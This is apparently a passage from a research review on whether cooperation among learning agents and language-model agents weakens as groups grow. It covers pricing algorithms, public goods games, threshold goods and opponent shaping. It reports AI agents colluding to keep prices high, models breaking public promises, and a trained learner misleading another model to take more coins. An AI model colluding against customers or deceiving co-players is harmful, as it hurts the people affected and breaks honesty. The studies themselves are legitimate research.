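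These theorems assume that the range of payoffs stays fixed as the group grows, which is roughly true when r is fixed. But if the per-head return stays at 0.5 and cooperation collapses in a group of 100, each member loses about 39 times their contribution in every round. Collective punishment then works even at a discount factor of about 0.1, because the stakes grow faster than the chance of being pivotal shrinks. The case against collective punishment is much stronger for a prize that members divide than for a good they can all use in full, such as a street lamp.

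### Bad apples

Some members may defect no matter what others do. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that such members can make cooperation impossible in a large group, even if everyone else is extremely patient and sees every action. Their result applies to anonymous games, where a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others choose each action, as in the linear public goods game.

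Suppose nobody knows exactly how many bad apples there are. A rational player who starts to defect in every round then looks like one more of them. If the group might easily contain 101 bad apples instead of 100, it cannot respond very differently to the extra defector, so a player who imitates a bad apple must earn about as much as a real one. In equilibrium, imitation cannot earn a player more than behaving like the other rational players. But in a public goods game, defectors always earn more than contributors in the same round, so rational players can contribute only rarely.

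The strength of the result depends on Δ, the difference between the probability distribution of the number of bad apples and the same distribution shifted up by one. If each player is a bad apple independently and the group is large, Δ is about 0.37 when one bad apple is expected and 0.04 when 100 are. In a public goods game with r = 2, rational players can contribute in at most a fraction 4Δ of rounds. With one expected bad apple, 4Δ is above 1, so the result sets no limit. The limit is 16% of rounds with 100 expected bad apples and 1.6% with 10,000. As before, it is much weaker if payoffs grow with the group.

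The argument requires players to be uncertain how many bad apples there are. If everyone knew that there were exactly 100, a 101st defector would reveal that someone was imitating a bad apple. The argument also fails when players meet in pairs and recognise one another, because each pair can then keep up its own reciprocal relationship and ignore the bad apples. But two particular members of a large population rarely meet, so such relationships require more patience as the population grows.

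Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, asked whether targeted rewards and punishments can solve the problem. They found that this depends on whether a group can push a defector's payoff below the population average. If it can't, defectors do at least as well as everyone else, and rational players defect too.

Voluntary rewards do not pass this test. Suppose members of a large group can send money to those who contribute, at a small transaction cost. A member who neither contributes nor sends money still does better than average, because the payments only move money among the others, minus the transaction costs. Rational players therefore end up giving almost nothing, even though they can reward exactly those who contribute. Involuntary fines work because they can leave a defector worse off than the rest, which supports Olson's emphasis on compulsory taxes.

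Rewards can work if they come from outside the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky found that one sufficiently rich principal, or several whom everyone knows to be rational, can pay many agents to contribute. If each principal might be a miser who never pays, payments and contributions nearly disappear in a large population.

Cooperation also depends on how far its benefits spread. Suppose players meet in pairs, and helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1, raises the partner's by 3 and raises every bystander's by X. Players can punish defectors by refusing to help when paired with them, but defectors still benefit whenever others help one another. If X is below 1, patient players who see every action can keep defectors' payoffs below the average, and rational players can cooperate. If X is above 1, defectors gain so much as bystanders that their payoffs stay above the average, and cooperation fails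 in a large group.

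## How groups of learning agents behave as they grow

Weaker reciprocity is only one possible reason that learning agents cooperate less as their group grows. The agents may respond to one another as strongly as before but fail to settle on a joint course of action. Or they may act from fixed habits and hardly respond to one another, in which case reciprocity cannot influence them at any group size.

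### Pricing algorithms

Sellers who compete on price face a social dilemma. They all earn more, at their customers' expense, if all keep prices high, but each gains by undercutting the rest. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms could keep prices high without being instructed to. They used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, and revises an estimate whenever it tries that price in that situation. Here, a situation was the set of prices that all the sellers had charged in the previous period.

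The researchers measured success on a scale from 0%, the profit under competition, to 100%, the profit of a monopoly. Two sellers reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%. In early experiments with people, four or more sellers almost never kept prices high without an explicit agreement.

Calvano and colleagues also tested for reciprocity. After two algorithms had finished learning, they forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both usually returned to the old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the retaliation made the initial price cut unprofitable. With three or four sellers, the retaliation lasted longer and was generally harsher, so a lack of retaliation does not explain why profits fell.

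Part of the drop from 85% to 64% occurred because learning became harder. With 15 possible prices, each algorithm's table had 3,375 entries when there were two sellers and more than 750,000 when there were four, but the amount of experimentation stayed the same. When the researchers adjusted the learning settings to compensate, three sellers reached about 75%, roughly half of the way back to 85%.

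Random experimentation may become more disruptive as sellers are added. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that an algorithm cannot learn to collude with a rival that sets prices at random, because that rival never punishes a price cut. If each seller tries a random price 5% of the time, a seller with one rival faces a random price in 5% of periods, while a seller with nine rivals faces at least one in 37% of periods. The paper also found that more advanced algorithms sometimes learned to collude much faster than Q-learning, which typically needs hundreds of thousands of periods.

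The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a Q-learning experiment in which profits fell quickly as firms were added but stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten. Profits above the competitive level are weak evidence of reciprocity on their own, because *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that any number of Q-learning firms can get stuck at high prices when they never learn that undercutting pays. Such firms give one another no reason to keep prices high. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also warns against equating high prices with collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning with enough experimentation does not collude, and it found little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

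### Language models as sellers

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a similar pricing problem to copies of a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They prompted each copy to maximise long-run profit with a discount factor of 0.95 and showed it up to 100 past rounds, including its rivals' prices. They ran ten games for each number of sellers and counted prices as settled once they had stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

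They compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and reported that prices were 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% higher with two, three, four and five sellers. But the competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows, so the table gives competitive and monopoly prices recalculated from their demand formula for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Competitive price | Increase over competitive price | Distance towards monopoly price |
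|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 208 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 542 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | Never (1,000 rounds) | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | 26% |

(The price for five sellers is the lowest one in the final round, averaged over the ten games.)

With this correction, five sellers still charge noticeably more than the competitive price. Three sellers charge an average of $2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price, but copies of the same model might also easily converge on $2.00 because it is a round number.

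The longer settling times in larger groups suggest poorer coordination. Keppo and colleagues favour this explanation because the models' written reasoning became more defensive as sellers were added, and in groups of five it often mentioned the danger of being undercut. They caution that such text does not show how a model reaches its decision. Weaker reciprocity could also produce the same prices. In pairs, hiding one seller's past prices from the other reduced the increase from 22% to 7%, which suggests that reacting to a rival matters. The researchers did not repeat this test with more sellers.

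Changing the prompt had a larger effect than any change in the number of sellers. Two copies of another model, GPT-5-mini, charged 57% more than the competitive price when told to be patient, and 29% less when also told to avoid collusion.

Sellers of different sizes can behave differently even when they use the same model. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce. The larger firms held back output, which kept the price high, while the smallest produced more than it would have under ordinary competition. Its reasoning was that its output was too small to break the arrangement, so it acted on the expectation that nobody would respond. Olson called this pattern the exploitation of the great by the small.

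### Groups of 4 and 64

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger groups. Asking a language model for a decision every round is expensive, so they had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and prompted each model for both "collective" and "selfish" strategies. The programs had access to the number of players who had cooperated but not to their identities.

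The strategies played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. The first was a linear public goods game with a multiplier of 2. The second was a collective-risk game, in which everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third, players harvested a shared resource, such as a forest, that could run out if too many of them took too much.

The researchers then simulated cultural evolution. Each of 512 users chose a model and an attitude, played in randomly formed groups of 4 or 64, and tended to copy users who earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% for the worst possible group total and 100% for the best.

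| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Many of the strategies were conditional, so fixed habits cannot be the whole explanation. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies most resembled the rule to cooperate only if all three co-players did so in the last round. Claude's and GPT's were closer to the rule to cooperate only if at least one co-player did.

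But the collapse can't be attributed to weaker reciprocity alone either. The multiplier stayed at 2 as groups grew from four to 64, so the per-head return in the public goods game fell from 0.5 to 0.03. Small groups also benefit from chance, as Willis and colleagues point out. When 40% of users are collective, about one in 40 groups of four is entirely collective and attracts imitators, but practically no groups of 64 are. Raising the multiplier to 32 for groups of 64 would keep the per-head return at 0.5 and show how much of the collapse remains.

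A separate test without imitation mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of up to 256. In the shared-resource game, four-player groups of Gemini strategies did well whatever the mix. With 64 players, even groups using only Gemini's collective strategies achieved just half of the possible welfare, whereas Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every size. Since the models faced the same payoffs, the difference must come from the strategies they wrote. The strategies mostly depended on how much of the resource was left, so Gemini's failure probably had little to do with reciprocity.

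### Coordination without a temptation to defect

In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) studied coordination by itself, using a game in which nobody gains by defecting. Groups of 2 to 17 players had 15 rounds to match a hidden target. In each round, every player submitted a number, and the group won if the numbers added up to the target. After each round, players learned only whether the total was too high or too low and, in half of the games, by how much.

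The table shows the average number of rounds in games where players learned the size of the error, counting an unsolved game as 15 rounds. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the human results come from an earlier experiment with the same game.

| Players | 2–3 | 4–7 | 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
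| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

Larger groups did worse in every row except one, where the 15-round limit may hide a tiny difference, so coordination gets harder with size even when everyone wants the same thing. The comparison for the largest groups uses only four human groups, and these models are now well behind the best available.

If a group of ten has a total that is 50 too high and every player subtracts 50, the total drops by 500. To correct the error exactly, each player could subtract 5, or one player could subtract 50 while the others keep their numbers. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error, while groups of models corrected about 139% and so overshot. People also divided the work, with the share who kept the same number for a whole game rising from 4% in the smallest groups to 19% in the largest. No model ever kept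 the same number for a whole game.

These models responded too strongly to the group. Maini and colleagues got another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number more often by training it further, so training can reduce the constant switching. In a social dilemma where players see only a total, such switching could make a cooperative group look unreliable.

### Fixed habits

Models can behave very differently even when group size and payoffs stay the same. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play a 15-round public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. Before each round, the players chose whether to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

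Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a player as a free rider if it contributed five tokens or fewer. By this measure, o1-mini was a free rider 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, compared with 0% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, was never a free rider at its medium setting. Some models kept much the same strategy regardless of results, while the cooperation of others declined or fluctuated. The researchers did not vary group size, so their results show how much the choice of model matters but not whether reciprocity weakens as groups grow.

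*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested whether nine models kept public promises in groups of three to ten. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, the average rate of lying stayed between 35% and 41% with no trend across group sizes, even though each member of a larger group has more reason to hope that someone else will volunteer. This is evidence of a fixed habit that does not depend on group size.

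Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) designed a more direct test in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players started with 40 units each and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a catastrophe could wipe out everyone's savings. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, so contributing that much is worthwhile for the group only if the probability of catastrophe is at least one half.

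In groups of identical models, four of the five models tested contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although this only wasted their money. Contributions at zero risk depended partly on the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 18.0 units with neutral wording, but only 0.3 after the researchers added that only its own final payoff mattered.

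The researchers then placed one model among five scripted partners. The table shows the model's total contribution in units when its partners always gave nothing and when they always gave the maximum.

| Model | Partners give nothing | Partners give the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 |
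| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 |

The models did respond to their partners, despite the paper's title. For all but Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, and risk explained very little. But only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly gave more when its partners were generous. Three models gave less, so their partners would not have gained by being generous. Giving less can be sensible, because five partners giving the maximum reach the target by the sixth round without help. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 gave more after the outcome was certain, which is harder to defend.

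Huynh and colleagues also let models spread by imitation in populations of 6 and 30, with groups of six in both. In the population of 6, which was a single group, imitation favoured the model that contributed least. In the population of 30, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its share, when the risk was moderate or high. A larger population is therefore not necessarily bad for cooperation if groups stay small.

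### Telling the explanations apart

As in the linear response model, a group of language models can remain responsive as a whole while each member loses influence. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly the majority's opinion pulled on individual models in groups of 20 to 500. For the three models tested, the pull stayed about the same or rose slightly with group size. If the pull is constant, each member has about 26 times less influence on another in a group of 500 than in a group of 20. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that in a coordination game, groups above a critical size behaved as deterministic predictions said they would, so one agent's unusual behaviour is unlikely to change the outcome in such a group.

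A model's response to the average contribution of others is fairly easy to measure. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, told small Qwen 2.5 models what the others had contributed on average and recorded what the models did next. This separates a model's response from the variation in a real game. In full ten-round games among four players, the models' contributions stayed flat or rose, while people's contributions typically fall. Repeating the measurement with different stated group sizes would show whether the response itself weakens as groups grow.

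Calvano and colleagues measured one player's influence directly by forcing a price cut, but this is harder to do in a large group. Suppose an agent's responsiveness is 0.8 and it cooperates about half the time. When one co-player switches from defecting to cooperating, the agent becomes 27 percentage points more likely to cooperate in a group of 4 but only 1.3 points more likely in a group of 64. Detecting the change reliably takes about 55 trials per condition in the small group and about 24,000 in the large one. An experimenter can avoid this problem by scripting all the co-players to switch together. If the agent's cooperation then changes by 80 points at both group sizes, the agent is just as responsive in the large group, and only each co-player's share of the influence has shrunk. If its cooperation doesn't change at either size, the agent has a fixed habit.

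Researchers can test for coordination problems by letting the agents communicate. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if everyone else cooperates. A one-word message from each player raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%, so the players had previously failed to cooperate because they couldn't coordinate. In a public goods game with punishment and a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs, because other players exploited and punished those who signalled cooperation. Contributions reached 100% with a multiplier of 4, but at that multiplier a player in a group of four gains nothing by defecting.

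The effect of payoffs needs to be tested separately from the effect of group size. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) kept groups at three players and used multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, which gave per-head returns from 0.37 to 0.97. Running the same comparison at several group sizes, with scripted co-players and with and without messages, would show whether a larger group weakens an agent's response, makes coordination harder or merely lowers the return on contributing.

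## Steering several learners at once

A shaper influences a learner in two steps. The shaper's conditional behaviour changes which actions earn the learner more, and the learner's next update then changes what the shaper earns. In a larger group, the first step affects each learner less, though there are more learners to influence.

### From the shaper's behaviour to the learner's incentive

Suppose that each player's cooperation brings every other member b, and that a lone shaper follows the average of its n − 1 co-players with responsiveness β. When a learner cooperates once more, the shaper becomes β/(n − 1) more likely to cooperate in the next round. Before discounting, this adds

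bβ/(n − 1)

to the learner's incentive to cooperate. If nobody else responds, the learner drifts towards cooperation only when this amount exceeds the net cost.

The table uses a net cost of 1 and b = 2, as in the two-player prisoner's dilemma at the start, with a fully responsive shaper (β = 1).

| Players (n) | Incentive added for each learner | Each learner's incentive after the net cost | Added incentive, summed over all learners |
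|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | +1.00 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.22 | −0.78 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.02 | −0.98 | 2 |

LOLA's shaping term behaves the same way. With several co-players, it becomes a sum with one entry for each of them. The shaper still gains the per-head return b when a learner cooperates more, but its effect on the direction in which that learner learns shrinks to 1/(n − 1) of its value in a pair. Since the sum has n − 1 entries, it stays constant as long as b does. If the multiplier r is fixed instead, b falls as the group grows, and so does the sum.

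But each learner follows its own incentive, regardless of the total across learners. Suppose an update changes a learner's probability of cooperating by one percentage point for each unit of incentive. Without a shaper, every learner becomes one point less likely to cooperate at each update. In a pair, the shaper turns this fall into a rise of one point. In a group of five, it reduces the fall to half a point for each of the four learners. The shaper adds a total of two points per update in both cases, but the learner in the pair ends up cooperating, while the four learners in the group still end up defecting, half as fast as they would without a shaper.

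The calculation assumes that the shaper keeps to one rule. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a shaper can gain by changing its rule as the learner changes. Over 50 matches of a two-player prisoner's dilemma, the shaper got a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. When the researchers made the shaper use its final strategy from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. The final strategy gave the learner little reason to cooperate, so the sequence of strategies before it must have produced the cooperation. Such a sequence is probably harder to arrange for several learners, because they may be at different stages and, in a public goods game, the shaper has to make the same move towards all of them.

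### Noise from the other learners

A learner has to discover its incentive by trial and error, and co-players other than the shaper make this harder. Doubling the number of co-players halves the reward from the shaper's response and roughly doubles the variance that all the co-players' moves add to the learner's reward. A learner that judges its actions by total reward then needs about eight times as much experience to detect the shaper's response as reliably.

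The other learners are changing too. In a group of five with b = 2, suppose an update makes three of the learners 10 percentage points less likely to cooperate. The fourth then loses 0.6 a round whatever it does, which is more than the 0.5 that the shaper's response is worth. If it relies on rewards from before the update, it may misjudge the effect of its own choices. It can avoid this by comparing only rounds played between the same two updates, when everyone's strategy is fixed.

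The shaper has a milder version of the problem. Its total effect on the learners can stay constant as their number grows, but the chance variation in their progress adds up. If that variation is independent across learners, a shaper with four learners needs about four times as many trials as a shaper with one to tell whether a change in its strategy helped. Poor estimates can also hamper shaping for other reasons. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026), which describes a way to steer co-players' beliefs, reports that its results in complex hidden-role games were sensitive to how well the shaper estimated future rewards.

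In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) addressed a similar dilution, which occurs even with one learner. Learners usually average over a batch of games before they update, so one act by the shaper in a batch of B games has only about 1/B of the effect it would have alone. The researchers derived a learning rule for the shaper that adds up these small effects over the whole batch. Under an earlier method, the shaper defected from the start because the method gave too much weight to rewards from the current game and too little to the effects on learning.

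This remedy applies only partly to groups. In a batch, the same shaper plays in all B games, so its small effects accumulate on one learner. In a group, its effects are spread across different learners, and most of what each learner earns depends on players the shaper does not control.

### One shaper among two to four learners

Souly and colleagues ran what appears to be the only published test of a lone shaper among several learners. They compared naive learners, LOLA agents and agents using SHAPER in groups of three, four and five, with five training runs for each condition. The naive learners updated after every episode of 100 rounds. SHAPER, a method from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), needs no model of how the others learn.

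A SHAPER agent keeps its memory throughout a trial of 1,000 episodes, so it can observe how its co-players change over 100,000 rounds. Its underlying strategy stays fixed until the trial ends. The researchers improved this strategy through artificial evolution, trying many variants and basing the next generation on the most successful.

The agents played four games:

| Game | Payoffs | Cooperators the group needs |
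|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting adds 1, and each cooperating co-player adds 2 | No minimum |
| Snowdrift | Those who shovel share a fixed cost, and everyone can use the road | One |
| Tragedy of the commons | Everyone gets 5 if enough players pay 3 | Two of three, three of four, or three of five |
| Stag hunt | Each hunter pays 3 and, if the hunt succeeds, adds 6/n to everyone's payoff | A majority |

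SHAPER achieved higher total welfare than LOLA in most of the games. It exploited two naive learners in all four games, but its success varied against three or four. As the groups grew, both shaping methods lost their welfare advantage over naive learning. Souly and colleagues suggested that shaping may not work well when the number of players is very large, although they tested only three group sizes.

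SHAPER had particular trouble in the stag hunt and the tragedy of the commons, where cooperation is rewarded only if enough players cooperate. It exploited its co-players most heavily in the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift. In the other games it sometimes earned about as much as they did, and where it could not exploit them, it accepted a lower reward to avoid an outcome that was bad for everyone.

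The prisoner's dilemma provides the clearest evidence about group size, because the net cost stays at 1 and b at 2 as the group grows. In the stag hunt, the amount that each hunter adds to everyone's payoff falls from 2 in a group of three to 1.2 in a group of five, so the payoffs alone reduce a shaper's leverage. The tragedy of the commons does not become steadily harder with size. Souly and colleagues point out that players who choose at random meet the requirement 31% of the time in a group of four and 50% in a group of five.

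Welfare can fall because the shaper loses influence over the learners, because the learners fail to coordinate, or because the shaper exploits them more. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare at least rises in proportion to the number of cooperators, so it indicates how much the group cooperates. To measure the shaper's influence directly, an experimenter could compare a learner's reward gradient with the shaper's responsiveness fixed at 0 and at 1, for each group size.

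### Several shapers and the one-third share

Souly and colleagues also varied the number of shapers. In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the group were shapers. It fell when shapers became a majority, and the researchers attributed this to shapers exploiting the remaining learners too heavily. In snowdrift, where one player can clear the road for everyone, adding shapers raised welfare by helping settle which learner would clear it.

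In the other two games, more shapers generally did not help. Two shapers coordinated in groups of three, with one cooperating alongside the learner and the other defecting, but they failed in larger groups. This is weak support for shaping, because the shapers in each group had evolved together and never played with shapers from other groups. Shapers that had not evolved together might do worse.

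For proportional tit-for-tat players, the condition k ≥ n − r gives the same fraction as the prisoner's dilemma result. The per-head return in this game is 2/3, so r = 2n/3 and the condition becomes k ≥ n/3. The next table shows how much a learner that switches permanently to cooperation eventually gains per round from the reciprocators' responses. This gain must be at least 1 to cover the net cost.

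| Players (n) | One reciprocator | Two reciprocators | Three reciprocators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 4.00 | – |
| 4 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 3.00 |

In a group of three, one reciprocator is just enough for the learner to break even. In groups of four or more, one is not enough, and the learner needs two. With the discount factor of 0.96 that the naive learners used, one reciprocator is not quite enough even in a group of three, because the gain drops to 0.96.

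Souly and colleagues did not make this comparison, and the match may be a coincidence. In groups of three to five, "about a third" can only mean one or two shapers. SHAPER also may not play anything like proportional tit-for-tat. It exploits learners, so it probably responds to them less than fully, and at β = 0.8 the share required in a large group rises to about 42%.

The calculation also does not explain why welfare fell when there were more shapers, since the table shows that every additional reciprocator gives a learner more reason to cooperate. Perhaps a third was best because each shaper that mostly defects leaves the group with one fewer cooperator. The best number would then be the smallest that still keeps the learners cooperating.

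### Later experiments with two players

Most later work on shaping has studied only two players, including all the experiments so far on shaping between language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, the first of these, used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small model, as the players. The naive learner updated after every 20-round game. The shaper updated only after five such games and received a running count of all outcomes.

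Two naive copies learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and earned 1 each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The learner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, so its own updates had led it to a worse strategy. In a stag hunt, however, replacing one learner with a shaper raised both players' average reward from 1.30 to 3.96. Giving a naive learner a summary of the current game did not produce these effects, so the shaper's advantage did not come from extra information alone.

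A shaper can also influence a learner without exploiting it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent favour acts that help its co-player when its own recent results have been better than expected, and acts that harm the co-player when those results have been worse. The models learned to reciprocate in most of the eight runs but became greedy in two.

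Piche and colleagues then froze the trained models and trained a naive learner against them in a game about dividing coins. The learner found that it earned the most by cooperating. When it trained instead against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, it learned to mislead that model and take more of the coins. A fixed reciprocal strategy can thus be enough to steer a learner in a pair, where the reciprocator responds to only one co-player.

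Two other studies mention groups or pools of agents, but every game in them has two players. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents trained in a pool with naive learners exploited them and cooperated with one another. Without naive learners in the pool, the learning-aware agents failed to cooperate. In a game about keeping a river clean, naive learners did more of the cleaning than the shaper, but they earned more than they did with shapers trained by earlier methods.

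In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained cooperation without separate naive learners. Their agents spent half of their training games with one another and half with randomly chosen fixed strategies. Playing such varied opponents taught them to work out a co-player's strategy and adapt to it within a single game, but this adaptation also made them exploitable. When two agents that had learned to exploit it met, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

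When agents from a large pool play in pairs, each can still direct its entire response at one other player, which it cannot do when the whole pool plays a single game. These studies therefore do not test how responses are diluted in larger groups, and neither does the tournament among shaping methods that Lee and colleagues ran in late 2026.

### Larger groups made up mostly of shapers

A lone shaper has been tested with at most four learners, in Souly and colleagues' groups of five. In experiments with larger groups, most or all of the agents are shapers.

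*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) tests its method in a seven-player game in which apples grow back only if enough other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played with two agents that overharvested. The five scored an average of 1.63, on a scale where 0 is the score of a random agent and 1 that of a selfish agent trained for a long time. No other method scored above 0.94. The researchers selected the best of ten trained agents for this test, so a typical one may do worse. The result is also weak evidence of what a single trained agent could achieve, because five of the seven players used the same strategy.

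*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies the same method to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. With several co-players, the formula adds up how much an act benefits each of them, then multiplies the total by a measure of how well the agent has been doing. Because that measure is the same for every co-player, an agent that has done badly becomes less inclined to help any of them, including those who cooperated.

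Even so, total wealth held up in simulations with as many as ten agents. Agents that each tried to maximise the whole group's reward did worse once there were more than two companies and two investors. These results are limited evidence that shaping works in larger groups, because all the companies shared one strategy and all the investors another. Every update changed a whole class of agents at once, so no agent had to influence independent learners by itself.

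Some of the cooperation may not have come from shaping. The researchers explain that early in training, an agent's estimates of future reward lag behind its improving performance, so the agent keeps doing better than it expected. The formula then favours acts that benefit the others, much as if the agent were rewarded for their gains. Agents with this bias could learn to cooperate even if none of them affected how the others learned.

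## Whether thresholds make one player decisive

In the linear public goods game, every contribution adds the same amount, so no single player has much influence on the outcome. Some goods are all or nothing, like a bridge, which is useless if half its span is missing. If such a good requires at least k contributors, one player can sometimes decide whether everyone gets it.

A threshold can also lie in the players' strategies. When members cooperate only if enough others did in the last round, one defection can lead the whole group to defect, even if the good itself has no threshold. Such a threshold matters only if enough players adopt it, unlike a threshold in the payoffs, which applies whatever the players do.

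### The chance of being pivotal

A player is pivotal for a threshold good if exactly k − 1 of the n − 1 others contribute. If each of them contributes independently with probability p, the chance of this is

C(n − 1, k − 1) · pᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 players from n − 1. The table gives the result when the good requires a bare majority.

| Players (n) | Contributors required (k) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.3 |
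|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 21 | 11 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 101 | 51 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The column for p = 0.5 is close to the best case. The number of contributors typically varies by about √n, so the probability that it equals one particular number falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. In the other columns, the expected number of contributors is well below the threshold, and a large group rarely reaches it by chance.

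In a linear game with the same total benefit, each of 101 contributions would supply about 0.01 of it. A threshold gives a contribution eight times that weight when p is 0.5, about the same weight when p is 0.4, and a thousandth of it when p is 0.3. Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, the chance of being pivotal is exactly 1/n, whatever the threshold. A threshold therefore concentrates a player's influence in groups that are already close to success, without raising it on average.

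Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, showed that if k stays fixed while the group grows, the highest possible chance of being pivotal levels off above zero, at about 37% for k = 2 and 18% for k = 6. But the chance reaches this maximum only when k − 1 of the other players contribute on average. With k = 2 and 1,000 players, that means each contributes about 0.1% of the time.

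A self-interested player contributes only if the chance of being pivotal is at least the cost divided by the benefit. If six contributors are required, contributing costs a fifth of the benefit, and everyone contributes with the same probability, this condition can be met only in groups of up to 22, and nobody contributes in larger groups. Nöldeke and Peña proved that even below this limit, each additional member lowers the chance of success and everyone's expected payoff in the best equilibrium where all players contribute with the same probability.

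The limit disappears if players can take different roles. If exactly k of them contribute, each contributor is certain to be pivotal at any group size. The players then need a way to decide which k of them will contribute.

### One volunteer or many

*Experimental investigations of binary threshold public good games* (Spiller and Bolle, 2017) describes the volunteer's dilemma, where k = 1, and a strict stag hunt, where k = n, as the extreme cases. In the volunteer's dilemma, a player is pivotal only if nobody else volunteers. If volunteering costs half the benefit, the equilibrium chance that each player volunteers falls from 29% in a group of three to 0.7% in a group of 100. The chance of being pivotal stays at one half because each of the other players volunteers less often. The chance that nobody volunteers rises from 35% to 50%.

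Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested this with 648 people, each of whom made a single decision. The benefit was €10, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The table shows the results for the €5 cost. The last column shows how often a given player would have been pivotal, calculated from the observed rate.

| Players | Predicted volunteers | Observed volunteers | Chance of being pivotal |
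|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 31% | 48% |
| 15 | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 39 | 2% | 23% | 0.005% |
| 103 | 0.7% | 21% | Practically zero |

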